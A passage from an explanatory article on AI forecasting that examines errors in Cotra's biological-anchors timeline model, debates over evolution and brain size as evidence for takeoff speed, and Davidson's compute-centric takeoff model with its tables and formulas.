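At the faster growth rate, the evolution anchor comes within reach sooner than the medium-horizon anchor does at the slower rate, even though it requires about three million times as much compute. Getting the growth rate wrong therefore mattered more than getting the anchor wrong by a factor of a million.

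About three quarters of the error in the growth rate came from algorithms and the rest from physical compute. If Cotra and Davidson had corrected only algorithmic progress, they would have forecast 14 years for the 13 orders of magnitude. If they had corrected only physical compute, they would have forecast 19 years.

Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. The model includes a boost from AI's own contribution to research, so the date reflects more than better inputs to Cotra's forecast. Without that boost, simple division still gives a similar date, 2031, for the medium-horizon anchor.

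### How Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained successive image-recognition models until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The most efficient model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency improved by about 70% a year.

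She then lowered this rate from 70% to about 30%, for two reasons. Researchers had been improving image recognition directly, with a clear benchmark to guide them, whereas nobody can test a method on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control. These arguments were reasonable, but they moved her estimate further from the later figure of 200%. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment caused about a third of the error, and the rest came from the image-recognition figure.

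Changing the model's settings didn't necessarily expose the problem. In 2022, Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of its original value, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He remarked that the changes made little difference, but some of them pushed the forecast later and at least one pulled it earlier, so they partly cancelled out.

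Changing only algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ignoring Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress, the date for the medium-horizon run in the earlier example moves from about 2045 to about 2033. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using a single value for algorithmic efficiency instead of a range. A range that included tripling every year would have put much more probability on dates around 2030. Cotra's model gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving by then.

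### How firm are the newer estimates?

The measured rate depends heavily on the field and on the level of performance researchers choose for the comparison, so 200% a year shouldn't simply replace 30% as the true value.

| Field | Period | Improvement in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, at the level of the 1995 computer champion | About 20 years from 1995 | 1.2-fold |
| Image recognition, at AlexNet's level | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
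| Solving a standard set of optimisation problems | 1996 to 2017 | 1.9-fold |
| Leading AI models, Epoch AI's estimate | 2020 to 2025 | 3.0-fold |

The chess figure comes from Christiano, in the debate that Alexander describes. A modern program could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the compute that the winner used, which makes the gains from twenty years of software research look modest. But Christiano also asked what it would take to reach the 2015 level of play. The gains look enormous by that test, because nobody could get the old program to that level just by giving it more compute.

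Scaling laws show why this happens. Suppose an old method and a new one perform equally well at some amount of compute, but reducible error falls as C<sup>−0.10</sup> with the old method and as C<sup>−0.15</sup> with the new one. With 100 times the compute, the new method performs as well as the old one with 1,000 times, a tenfold advantage. With 10,000 times the compute, the advantage is a hundredfold. The measured progress is ten times greater only because the comparison uses larger models.

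This supports Alexander's explanation of the error. AlexNet's level of performance was easy to reach by 2019, while a transformative model would be at the frontier, where new methods help most. But it also means that algorithmic progress and physical compute aren't independent, and multiplying their growth rates together doesn't account for this. Some of the threefold yearly gain may exist only because developers kept training larger models, and that part would shrink if growth in compute slowed.

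The remaining uncertainty about algorithmic progress still affects the date. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the 13 orders of magnitude take about 19 years with algorithms improving by 30% a year, 16 or 17 years at the image-recognition rate, 13 years at Epoch AI's rate, and 12 years at the 3.5-fold annual rate behind the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. The last two estimates, both for frontier models, are only a year apart, but their agreement doesn't show that the rate will last.

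The table of anchors does not account for the limit that spending puts on physical compute. By the time effective compute has grown by 13 orders of magnitude at the faster rate, to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, physical compute has grown ten-million-fold, to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. If hardware prices fall as Cotra expected, that training run would cost about $300 billion, which is roughly her ceiling on spending. Anchors much above 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP would therefore take longer to reach than the table shows, unless algorithms or hardware improved faster still.

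### Have the anchors themselves held up?

Alexander argues that AI progress since 2020 rules out the short-horizon anchor. By METR's measurements, AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet it isn't transformative. He also considers horizons of years unlikely, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year.

But METR's time horizon is the length of a task that an AI can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of experience needed for each piece of feedback in training. A model could learn from very short examples and then manage long tasks, which is one possibility Cotra discussed. She thought that predicting what comes next might teach a model most of the concepts it needs, so that longer tasks would require little extra training.

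The success of language models fits this fairly well, since they learn a great deal from predicting one token at a time. Developers have also used reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so their success isn't a clean test. Still, METR's results are weak evidence against the short-horizon anchor and may favour it. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute reaches that anchor's median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP around the end of 2027. If AI were still far from transformative well after that, the case against the anchor would be much stronger.

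### Does the brain's compute tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He argues that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much its designers understand about intelligence, so it has no fixed value to estimate from the brain. Moravec could extrapolate computing power, but to predict when AGI would arrive, he also needed to know how quickly that understanding would grow and how much compute would be enough at each level of understanding, and he knew neither.

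Yudkowsky illustrates this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we understand less about how the brain computes than about how it uses energy.

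He also argues that AGI could need less compute than a brain uses. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion operations a second, one after another. A fast serial computer can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse isn't generally possible. This is a good argument that an efficient AGI could exist on less hardware, but it doesn't show that anyone will soon know how to build it.

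Alexander illustrates the objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, extends the trend in ship size, and predicts spaceships for the year when ships become as big as the Moon. Alexander, with a little fudging, calculates that year as 2052. The scientist's mistake is to track size when the obstacle is learning how to build rockets.

Cotra's model accounts for better methods by steadily halving the compute required, but Yudkowsky doubts that this can represent a new paradigm. At the assumed rate, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, but he argues that researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute could not have reproduced the achievements of 2021. Mark Xu replies that every method has a range of scales in which more compute helps, and that new methods mostly extend this range. Researchers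 tend to find such methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. On this view, compute can still predict progress even though old methods would fail at modern scales.

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave a different defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method, but thinks it gives a rough upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that by the time developers can afford to train a huge network by brute force, they will probably have transformative AI, whether they use that method or a cheaper one. A new paradigm would only make it arrive sooner.

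This answers the objection that AGI may be built very differently from a brain, but it assumes that brute force would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. In 2021, he suspected that scaling up the GPT architecture with the training methods of the time would stop producing large gains around the level of GPT-4. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, but reinforcement learning and long reasoning contributed, so his exact claim remains untested. Alexander considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 a real change in the trend, but not the kind of paradigm shift he thought Yudkowsky was predicting.

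Karnofsky didn't treat the bound as very strict either. His median at the time was around 2060, later than the report's, because he thought such an extraordinary claim carried a burden of proof. Cotra used her result as a central estimate. She thought a cheaper way to build AI might bring it sooner, but problems with data, testing or regulation might delay it even after compute became affordable.

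Yudkowsky nevertheless expected AI to come sooner than the report forecast, because researchers would keep looking for better paradigms and would probably find one before 2050. The evidence so far supports his view of the timing more than his reason for it. The report's date looks too late, but mainly because the existing paradigm improved faster than Cotra assumed.

### One parameter can decide the date

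The blogger Nostalgebraist argued, in Alexander's summary, that the complicated model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it continues for long enough, developers can eventually afford the computing for almost any anchor, even a simulation of evolution. Nostalgebraist added that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

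Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist's aside proved more important than the main complaint. Moore's Law hasn't yet been the deciding factor, but Nostalgebraist was right that one or two growth rates drove the result. Cotra focused mostly on the anchors because they were so uncertain, spanning 13 orders of magnitude from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. The uncertainty about growth looked small because the gap between 30% and 200% a year is only about a third of an order of magnitude, but over 20 years it compounds to more than seven orders of magnitude.

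The growth rates in a corrected version therefore deserve as much caution as Cotra's critics applied to her anchors. The rerun gives 2030, which is close to what many forecasters already expect, but they have seen the same recent growth in compute and capability, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Yudkowsky raised a similar suspicion about the original date. He cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's 2052 was 32 years away at the time. A model with this many adjustable inputs can easily produce a date that matches prevailing opinion, though the coincidence doesn't make her calculation wrong.

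### Why the method says almost nothing about takeoff speed

Cotra's model gives a probability distribution for the date of one milestone, whereas takeoff speed depends on the time between two. The 21 years between her 10% date of 2031 and her 50% date of 2052 reflect her uncertainty about when that milestone will arrive. Whatever the true date is, the takeoff could last a month or fifty years.

The anchors are competing estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, not successive stages of a takeoff. If the short-horizon estimate is right, AI is already transformative at 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, and the higher figures don't describe any later stage. The long-horizon anchor is seven orders of magnitude higher, a gap that would take about seven years to cross at 10.7-fold annual growth. Those seven years aren't a forecast of the time between useful and transformative AI, even though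 Cotra thought short-horizon models could probably make more than 5% of economically valuable work much more efficient or automate it entirely.

Cotra's model also doesn't account for AI speeding up research. Spending, hardware prices and algorithms follow their assumed paths however much of the research AI can do. The calculation stops once a transformative model is affordable, so Cotra's date would be the same whether Good's intelligence explosion began the next day or never happened.

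The corrected growth rate affects takeoff forecasts in a limited way. If a later stage of AI needs a thousand times more effective compute than an earlier one, getting from one to the other takes 5.4 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 2.9 years at 10.7-fold. A forecaster would still have to justify the factor of a thousand and estimate how much AI speeds up research in the meantime, as Davidson tries to do in his extension.

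## Do brains and human evolution say anything about the speed of takeoff?

Cotra used brains and evolution to estimate how much compute advanced AI needs. They may also be evidence about takeoff speed, if they show how steeply capability rises when a mind gets more resources or a better design. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that builds nuclear reactors, then modest further progress might turn useful AI into AI that can do everything people do.

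### The argument from human evolution

A human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that if each improvement in intelligence were much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did. By the dates he mentions, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to modern humans.

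One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, which would hide the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the time is about 87,500 generations, or about two million years. Evolution would almost have stopped if improvements to the brain had become that unimportant.

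But this result is about reproductive success, not intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if people preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, a tiny mental improvement could have greatly increased reproductive success.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should spend the saved energy elsewhere. Human brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. But Yudkowsky thinks we can infer very little from the fourfold difference in size about how much intelligence the extra tissue adds. He attributes most of the gain to better algorithms, because organs can change size quickly and evolution would have produced humans much sooner if a larger brain had been enough.

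He concludes that self-improving AI would probably accelerate. Natural selection improved brains from outside at a roughly steady pace, and intelligence rose at least in proportion. An AI improving itself would get better at doing so with each improvement.

### Evolution was selecting for something else

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to pass on knowledge. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but would have brought individual chimpanzees little benefit. Once such abilities began to benefit individuals, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects them to find the easy gains early. He and Yudkowsky debated this argument in 2021.

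He adds that his story limits how much anyone can learn from human evolution. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that shifting selection pressures would produce a leap like this even if intelligence improves smoothly. The leap is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is inherently jumpy, so seeing it can at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy. A person who had put 25% on jumpy intelligence should raise that to no more than 40%.

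Yudkowsky accepts that progress would look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he argues that some small change to a brain must be able to improve many abilities together, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time and humans gained a huge range of abilities at once. Brains that evolved for chipping flint axes and outwitting other people could also do nuclear physics. He thinks AI developers could come across a similar change.

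This is a good argument that such changes exist. But a sudden leap would also require developers to find one late, when the other abilities it depends on are already in place.

### Could developers miss something simple too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI. Ngo gives the first claim a 50% probability and the second 30%.

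To assess the first, he asked why other animals have so little culture. He put 45% on Christiano's explanation that evolution didn't directly select for it, 15% on cultural skills being too complex for other animals, and 40% on culture not being very useful until a species is already good at thinking and at living in groups.

In that case, culture could take off suddenly even if selection never changed. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland which suggests that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts, counting the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps.

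On the second claim, Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. The longer researchers overlook an idea, the more compute they have when they try it, and the bigger its effect may be. Developers also tend to train AI on whatever they can measure and hope the skills carry over, so they could miss important abilities for much the same reason evolution did.

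But people can make up for what an AI lacks, whereas an animal has to survive with the abilities it has. Ngo acknowledges that this could make AI's economic value grow fairly smoothly even if developers overlook something big. A reader of his post added that progress could stay continuous even if developers were no better at optimising than evolution, as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness.

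Ngo found Christiano's reply plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Another reader objected that if Christiano needs both claims to be true, Ngo's own numbers imply an 85% chance that Christiano is wrong (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). Ngo answered that, after several layers of rebuttal, he was less confident that the argument was still about the right question.

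Reasoning models are a partial test of whether developers leave powerful ideas unused, and of how much capabilities jump when they finally use one. Reinforcement learning was decades old when OpenAI used it to train o1 to reason at length, which suggests that developers do leave such ideas unused. The speed-up in the Epoch index around that time was large, but far smaller than the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

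### How much of the gain came from culture?

Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago and steam engines are about 300 years old. Human brains did not grow to match these advances, and Neanderthals' brains may even have been larger than ours.

In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success mainly by culture. People copy skills from each other, keep the improvements and pass on far more than anyone could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people relied on, but didn't prepare it properly and wasted away. They were as intelligent as anyone else but lacked a recipe that the local people had refined over many generations.

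If Henrich is right, the Moon landing is poor evidence of what a better brain can do. Yudkowsky accepts that any progress credited to larger populations or writing can't also be credited to better brains. But he thinks culture and intelligence depend on each other, because chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains.

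He also doubts that culture was a one-time gain. People share knowledge slowly and imperfectly, so humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, while an AI could copy itself along with everything it has learned. He considers the objection that the first 1% brought most of the benefit, but replies that the much later printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

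### Does AI have a similar gain left?

In his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human evolution gives no evidence for the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden leap in AI's general abilities. Before culture, an animal learned a great deal during its life, but nearly all of that knowledge died with it, because genes pass on very little of what an individual learns. Culture let people pass this knowledge on, and human abilities rose sharply. AI training loses much less of what is learned, because it changes the model's parameters directly and every copy of the model has those changes. Pope therefore expects no comparable leap from better retention of knowledge, though he allows that AI could still speed up progress by contributing to AI research.

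AI still loses most of what it learns after training. A deployed model typically starts each new job with the same parameters, so whatever it worked out on the last one is lost unless somebody saved it. Suppose a million copies each do the equivalent of eight hours of skilled human work a day. Together they gain about 4,000 working years of experience daily, and hardly any of it reaches the other copies. An AI that could reliably combine this experience would have something like human culture, but much faster.

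Developers already recover some of this experience, for example by letting models keep notes between sessions and by training new models on the successful attempts of older ones. If these methods improve gradually, they will probably speed up progress without causing a sudden leap. Pope's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will exactly repeat what happened to humans, but it doesn't rule out large gains from AI systems sharing what they learn.

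### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

Comparative neuroscience can test whether human abilities required a new kind of brain. Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue and counting cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In her 2009 paper *The Human Brain in Numbers*, she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh more than 30 kilograms, compared with about 1.5 kilograms for a human brain.

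Other measurements also indicate that primate brains scale in a regular way. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* cites one estimate that the number of neurons rises with brain volume to the power of 0.9, and another that it rises in direct proportion. By the first estimate, a primate brain four times as large has about 3.5 times as many neurons. The number of synapses per unit of volume is about the same across primates.

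Neuron counts make it less likely that human intelligence required elaborate new machinery that AI developers might take decades to invent. But they don't show how the neurons are connected, so we can't use them to determine whether the gain came from size, wiring or culture. Yudkowsky agrees that our brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains but still attributes most of the gain to better algorithms. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so a few hundred thousand generations was too little time for a complex new organ to evolve.

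### From brain sizes to a FLOP gap

Davidson uses brains to estimate the "effective FLOP gap", his term for how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. He converts differences in brain size into differences in training compute in two ways. The first assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, so a model ten times as big needs a hundred times the compute. The second is based on people, who don't get more years of experience if their brains are bigger, so a brain ten times as big would use only ten times as much computation to learn.

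| Comparison | Assumed difference in brain power | Implied gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee and human | 10 times (3 from size, 3 from better algorithms) | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| Rat and human | 1,000 times (100 from size, 10 from better algorithms) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs |
| IQ 45 and IQ 155 | 10 times | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| IQ 70 and IQ 125 | About 3 times | 0.5 to 1 OOM |

The estimate based on rats is higher partly because people also spend much longer learning than rats do. Davidson thinks rats could perhaps do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, but he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

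Davidson's IQ figures come from studies of people, which he reads as suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so he estimates a gain of roughly 110 points. He calls this extrapolation heroic. Nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, and Yudkowsky warns that childhood nutrition or disease could explain some of the link between brain size and IQ.

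Davidson also thinks all these comparisons underestimate the gap, because AI's strengths are uneven. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI may therefore be able to do 20% of tasks early, because those tasks suit computers, while it is still far from able to do the rest.

On a scale from 1 to 5, he gives the animal comparisons a weight of 2 and the human ones a weight of 3. In his full report, he infers a gap of about 3 OOMs from the animal comparisons and 2 to 3 OOMs from the human ones, while his summary combines them into about 2. With evidence from AI included, his best guess is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Effective compute has recently grown by about one OOM a year. At that rate, the gaps in the table alone would take between six months and six years to cross, before any speed-up from AI's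 own research.

### What can a single transition support?

Human evolution counts against the theory that large gains in ability always require enormous increases in hardware. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Australopithecus* to humans didn't take a hundredfold increase in brain size, though the algorithms those brains ran also improved over millions of years.

Getting a speed from the same history is much harder. Suppose evolution took 600 million years to produce the brain of *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to produce ours. If AI research kept the same proportions and took 80 years to reach the level of *Homo erectus*, it would need only about three more months to reach ours. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this much, but he would be astonished if the second step took another 90 years. He admits that engineers might find the early steps much easier than evolution did and the later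 ones only slightly easier, though he thinks this is unlikely without specific evidence.

Computers beat the best human chess players long before robots could move around a cluttered room as well as a rat, so AI isn't acquiring abilities in the order that evolution produced them. There is little reason to expect the relative time between abilities to carry over either.

We also can't tell whether the human transition was typical. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so we can learn little about how hard it was from the fact that it happened here. Ngo looked for other cases in which evolution missed an important leap for a long time and suggested multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared. Neither example shows how quickly intelligence improves with a better brain.

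Brain size, wiring, language and culture all changed in our ancestors over the same few million years, so we can't separate their effects by studying that one history. AI developers can change one thing at a time, for example by training a larger model with the same method or giving the same model a better memory. Such experiments are much better evidence of how steeply AI's abilities rise with resources than a comparison of chimpanzees and humans is.

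## How does a compute-based model produce a takeoff time?

Brain comparisons give a rough idea of how far AI has to go from useful to fully capable, but not of how quickly it will get there. Davidson combined the two in his 2023 model:

takeoff time ≈ distance / average speed

Tom Davidson estimates that the effective FLOP gap, the distance AI must cross during takeoff, is between 1 and 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and most likely 4. The speed is the number of OOMs of effective compute that the largest training run gains each year. He calculates this speed with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, in which progress speeds up as AI crosses the gap, because AI does more and more of the research.

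### How wide is the gap?

Davidson's evidence from brains suggests a gap of about 2 OOMs, but evidence from AI points to a wider one. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's. Davidson compared what the two models could do and guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, a factor of 90,000, or about 5 OOMs. He adds that future GPT models looked likely to need 4 OOMs less compute for some language benchmarks than for others, and tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do.

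The gap would also be wide if AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from short training examples but needed long ones for the rest. Going from ten-second examples to month-long ones adds more than 5 orders of magnitude.

On the other hand, it's hard to automate only part of a job, because the person who does the whole job knows how its tasks fit together, and firms often take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. If takeoff leaves no time for that, an AI may have to be nearly good enough to do everything before it can usefully do 20%. That would narrow the gap by making the 20% mark harder to reach.

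Davidson's median estimate for training AGI is 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. He doubts that 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 300 times the largest run when he wrote, would be enough for AI to do 20% of tasks, so the gap between that level and AGI should be less than 9 OOMs. None of this evidence measures the gap directly, and the estimate of 4 OOMs is a compromise between conflicting evidence.

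### Speed without help from AI

Davidson first estimates how fast software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending would grow if nobody used AI for research. He assumes that the world at some point "wakes up" to AI's economic potential, and that investment then grows much faster:

- Worldwide spending on computing for AI doubles every three years.
- FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first, and faster later.
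- Software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years.

These add up to about 0.34 OOMs a year at first, and Davidson estimates about 0.4 in the longer run. Developers can temporarily raise the speed to about 0.7 by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. If that larger share covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, the other sources of growth have to cover 3, which takes about 8 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. The average speed across all 4 OOMs is therefore about 0.5 OOMs a year.

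The model predicts hardware and software progress from research spending. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles efficiency about 1.25 times for software and about 5 times for hardware. But cumulative spending responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If annual spending on hardware research suddenly starts growing by 17% a year instead of 5%, it takes about eight years for the cumulative total to grow by even 10% a year.

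### How automation speeds up research

To add AI's own contribution, Davidson treats research as a large set of tasks. When AI automates a share x of them, people move to the rest. If AI does half the tasks and produces as much per task as people do, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and research output doubles. In general, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − x).

Output can rise further because there may be far more AIs than people. But a laboratory with unlimited programmers still has to wait if only its few human scientists can decide which experiments to run. A parameter called ρ represents the strength of such bottlenecks. It is negative when tasks depend on each other, and the more negative it is, the less a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If AI produces k times as much on each automated task as people produce on each of the others, the standard formula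 is:

boost = 1/(1 − x) × (x × k<sup>ρ</sup> + 1 − x)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. With half the tasks automated, the boost is 2 when k is 1, and 6.6 when k is 100. Unlimited AI labour raises it only to 8, because human output on the other half of the tasks limits the total. With unlimited AI labour, the boost is 1/(1 − x)<sup>3</sup>.

| Share of tasks automated | Boost if AI only matches people | Boost with unlimited AI labour |
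|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when people have only a few tasks left to do. The full model limits this acceleration with a second bottleneck, because some research also needs physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold with the equipment available. The computing power available for experiments limits software research in the same way.

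In a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates how much AI will speed up AI research at the start of takeoff. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, he conservatively expects it to have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat more aggressive guess is that it will have automated 40% of those tasks, making the research 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up keeps growing after that, and in his simulations it shortens the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

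A simple calculation gives the same factor. If the automated share, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as AI crosses the gap, and the speed is multiplied by 1/(1 − x), each part of the gap takes only 1 − x times as long to cross. The average of 1 − x over that range is 0.4, so the crossing takes 40% as long. The exact match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores the extra AI labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

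### From eight years to three

Davidson's answer changes considerably as he adds assumptions:

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, no AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The full model initially gives a longer takeoff time than the toy model because it includes more bottlenecks. AI automation then cuts that time from 12 years to 5.

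The last row comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly chosen inputs. Davidson redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. That removed many cases that combined a wide gap with a low requirement for AGI, so the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff fell to about 4 years. Many runs also assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which brings the median takeoff down to about 3 years.

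His results table gives a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5, though his text puts the 90th at about 11. These figures assume that AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. The model therefore allows for a takeoff of less than a year or more than a decade.

### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

Davidson reran the analysis with a median requirement for AGI of about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>36</sup>. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 6.1.

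One reason is that the gap can't be as large if AGI takes less compute. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP isn't enough for 20% of tasks, the gap could be almost 9 orders of magnitude when AGI needs 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, but must be less than 4 when it needs 10<sup>31</sup>. The other reason is that if AGI is easy to reach, AI will be able to do 20% of tasks when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap just by increasing that share.

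This is consistent with Davidson's claim that a faster takeoff goes with a later AGI, because he holds the difficulty of AGI fixed. If AGI needs 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. If the gap is only 2 OOMs, AI can't do those tasks until 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, so it starts helping substantially with research later.

### Takeoff time at newer growth rates

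Crox took an annual growth rate of 10.7-fold from Epoch AI's data. At that rate, effective compute gains 1.03 OOMs a year instead of 0.5, so crossing a 4-OOM gap takes about 3.9 years without any speedup from AI automation. The last column below also applies Davidson's factor of 2.5 for automation.

| Effective FLOP gap | 0.5 OOMs a year | 10.7-fold annual growth | 10.7-fold growth, with AI automation |
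|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 7.8 years | 3.1 years |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the factor of 2.5 comes from simulations with slower growth. Developers may cross a very narrow gap before new research has time to help, and the recent growth in spending may end before they cross a very wide one. The average of 0.5 OOMs a year is also too slow for a 1-OOM gap, since developers could cross it mostly by putting more of the world's chips into one run. At 0.7 OOMs a year, crossing it would take 1.4 years.

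Doubling the growth rate halves the takeoff time, but varying the gap across its plausible range changes the takeoff time eightfold. In Davidson's own analysis, the training requirement for AGI matters most, the gap is second, and the penalty for adding researchers is third, since they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

### Problems with the model's structure

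The model can also behave in ways that are hard to justify. Raising the requirement for AGI from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> FLOP, while keeping the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10<sup>32</sup>, should not make the easy tasks easier. Yet the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>29.5</sup>, and the world wakes up to AI about two and a half years sooner.

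One critic traced this to the code, which spaces the milestones below 20% in proportion to the gap above 20%. That makes sense if whatever spreads out the hard tasks also spreads out the easy ones, but not if the hardest tasks need a kind of training that uses more compute. When the critic held the easy tasks fixed, the takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6.

The same critic objected to Davidson's claim that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. Davidson gets this result by widening the gap and holding every other input fixed, but the inputs may be connected. If AI is hard to fit into existing work, it may also help less with research. Changing ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 reduces the maximum boost from automating half of all tasks from 8 to 3.5. When the critic combined this change with a 7-OOM gap and removed the option of giving AI more time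 to think, takeoff in the model was slower and AGI came later.

Trent Kannegieter reviewed the report and gave five arguments for later dates. One weakness of the model is that it assumes people move immediately to the tasks AI can't yet do. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks but only half of the displaced workers find new ones. The remaining tasks then have 1.5 times as many people, not twice as many, so output rises less and there is less money for the next round of investment.

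### What the model leaves out

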